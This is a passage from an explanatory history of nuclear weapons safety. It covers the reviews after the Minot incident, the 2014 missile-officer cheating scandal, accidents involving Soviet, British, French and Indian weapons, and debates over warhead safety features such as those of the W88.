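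The Air Force investigated first. According to the record of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing, those who led the inquiry included an operations chief at Air Combat Command, which ran both bomber wings. Defense Secretary Robert Gates also wanted a review from outside the Air Force. The Defense Science Board (2007) carried it out and made 16 recommendations, though the review's leader, Larry Welch, was a retired general who had once commanded SAC. Welch told the Senate in February 2008 that inspections had gradually become too limited to show whether a unit was ready, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reported.

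That May a fire burned in a missile silo in Wyoming, and nobody noticed for five days. In June Gates removed the Air Force's civilian head and its top general, after investigators found that the service had also mistakenly shipped missile parts to Taiwan. He then asked James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, to lead another review. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticized Schlesinger's group for spending much of its effort arguing for the importance of nuclear weapons. Gates was partly responsible, because he had also asked the group to strengthen confidence in the nuclear deterrent.

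Later findings suggest that the reforms helped but did not last everywhere. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* reports that a further review by the board, about three and a half years after the flight, found progress but also some serious remaining problems. The board now recommended fewer inspections, which is compatible with Welch's earlier complaint, since inspections can be both frequent and shallow.

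In early 2014 the Air Force disclosed that dozens of missile officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. Two reviews ordered by Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel found worn-out equipment, poor morale and a culture that demanded perfect scores. Crews at three missile bases had been sharing a single set of tools for attaching warheads and sending the tools to one another by courier.

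### Other nuclear states

Much less is known about accidents outside the United States, and many of the known cases became public because another country could observe them. The Soviet submarine K-129 sank in the Pacific in 1968 with nuclear missiles aboard, and the United States found the wreck and raised part of it. In October 1986 an explosion in a missile tube crippled another Soviet submarine, K-219, which sank in the Atlantic with its warheads. There seems to be no public Soviet list of bomber or silo accidents comparable to the American one, and the lack of one is not evidence of how safe those weapons were.

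Democracies can be secretive too. In February 2009 a British and a French submarine, both built to carry nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic. France first said its submarine had probably hit a drifting container.

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a supersonic missile into Pakistan. The missile carried no nuclear warhead, but Pakistan had only minutes to judge what it was. India first blamed a technical malfunction, then dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. It has published little about any change to the equipment that would prevent the same mistake from launching another missile. Sagan's account would predict that India would blame a few officers and disclose little else.

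### Whether the corrections prevented repeats

Ending the airborne alert is the clearest success. Since Thule, the United States is not known to have had another accident that scattered plutonium from a nuclear weapon. Grounding the bombers removed the danger of a crash in flight, whatever the cause. NORAD's repairs after its 1979 false alarm, by contrast, closed one path for bad data but left another open.

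The accident record provides much less evidence about the new safety devices. No American bomber is known to have crashed with nuclear weapons aboard since 1968, so hardly any accident has tested them. There is still a good case for them, based on experiments and on a design that fails safely. The six warheads at Minot were of a type that had both the links and the less sensitive explosive, so a crash on that flight would have been much less dangerous than the one at Goldsboro, even though every check on the ground had failed.

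By 1995 the Drell panel's concerns had mostly been resolved, largely because the military had retired the older weapons, according to *Nuclear Weapons Safety* by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for disarmament. The end of the Cold War thus brought about within five years much of what Sandia's engineers had sought since 1974.

The panel's concern about the design of the W88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident submarine missiles, remained. The W88 uses the older explosive and sits close to rocket fuel that can detonate. The Navy could have used the safer explosive by carrying seven warheads on each missile instead of eight, or by accepting a somewhat shorter range or a smaller yield. It kept the original design, and when the United States refurbished the W88 in the 2020s, it replaced the ageing explosive with more of the same kind.
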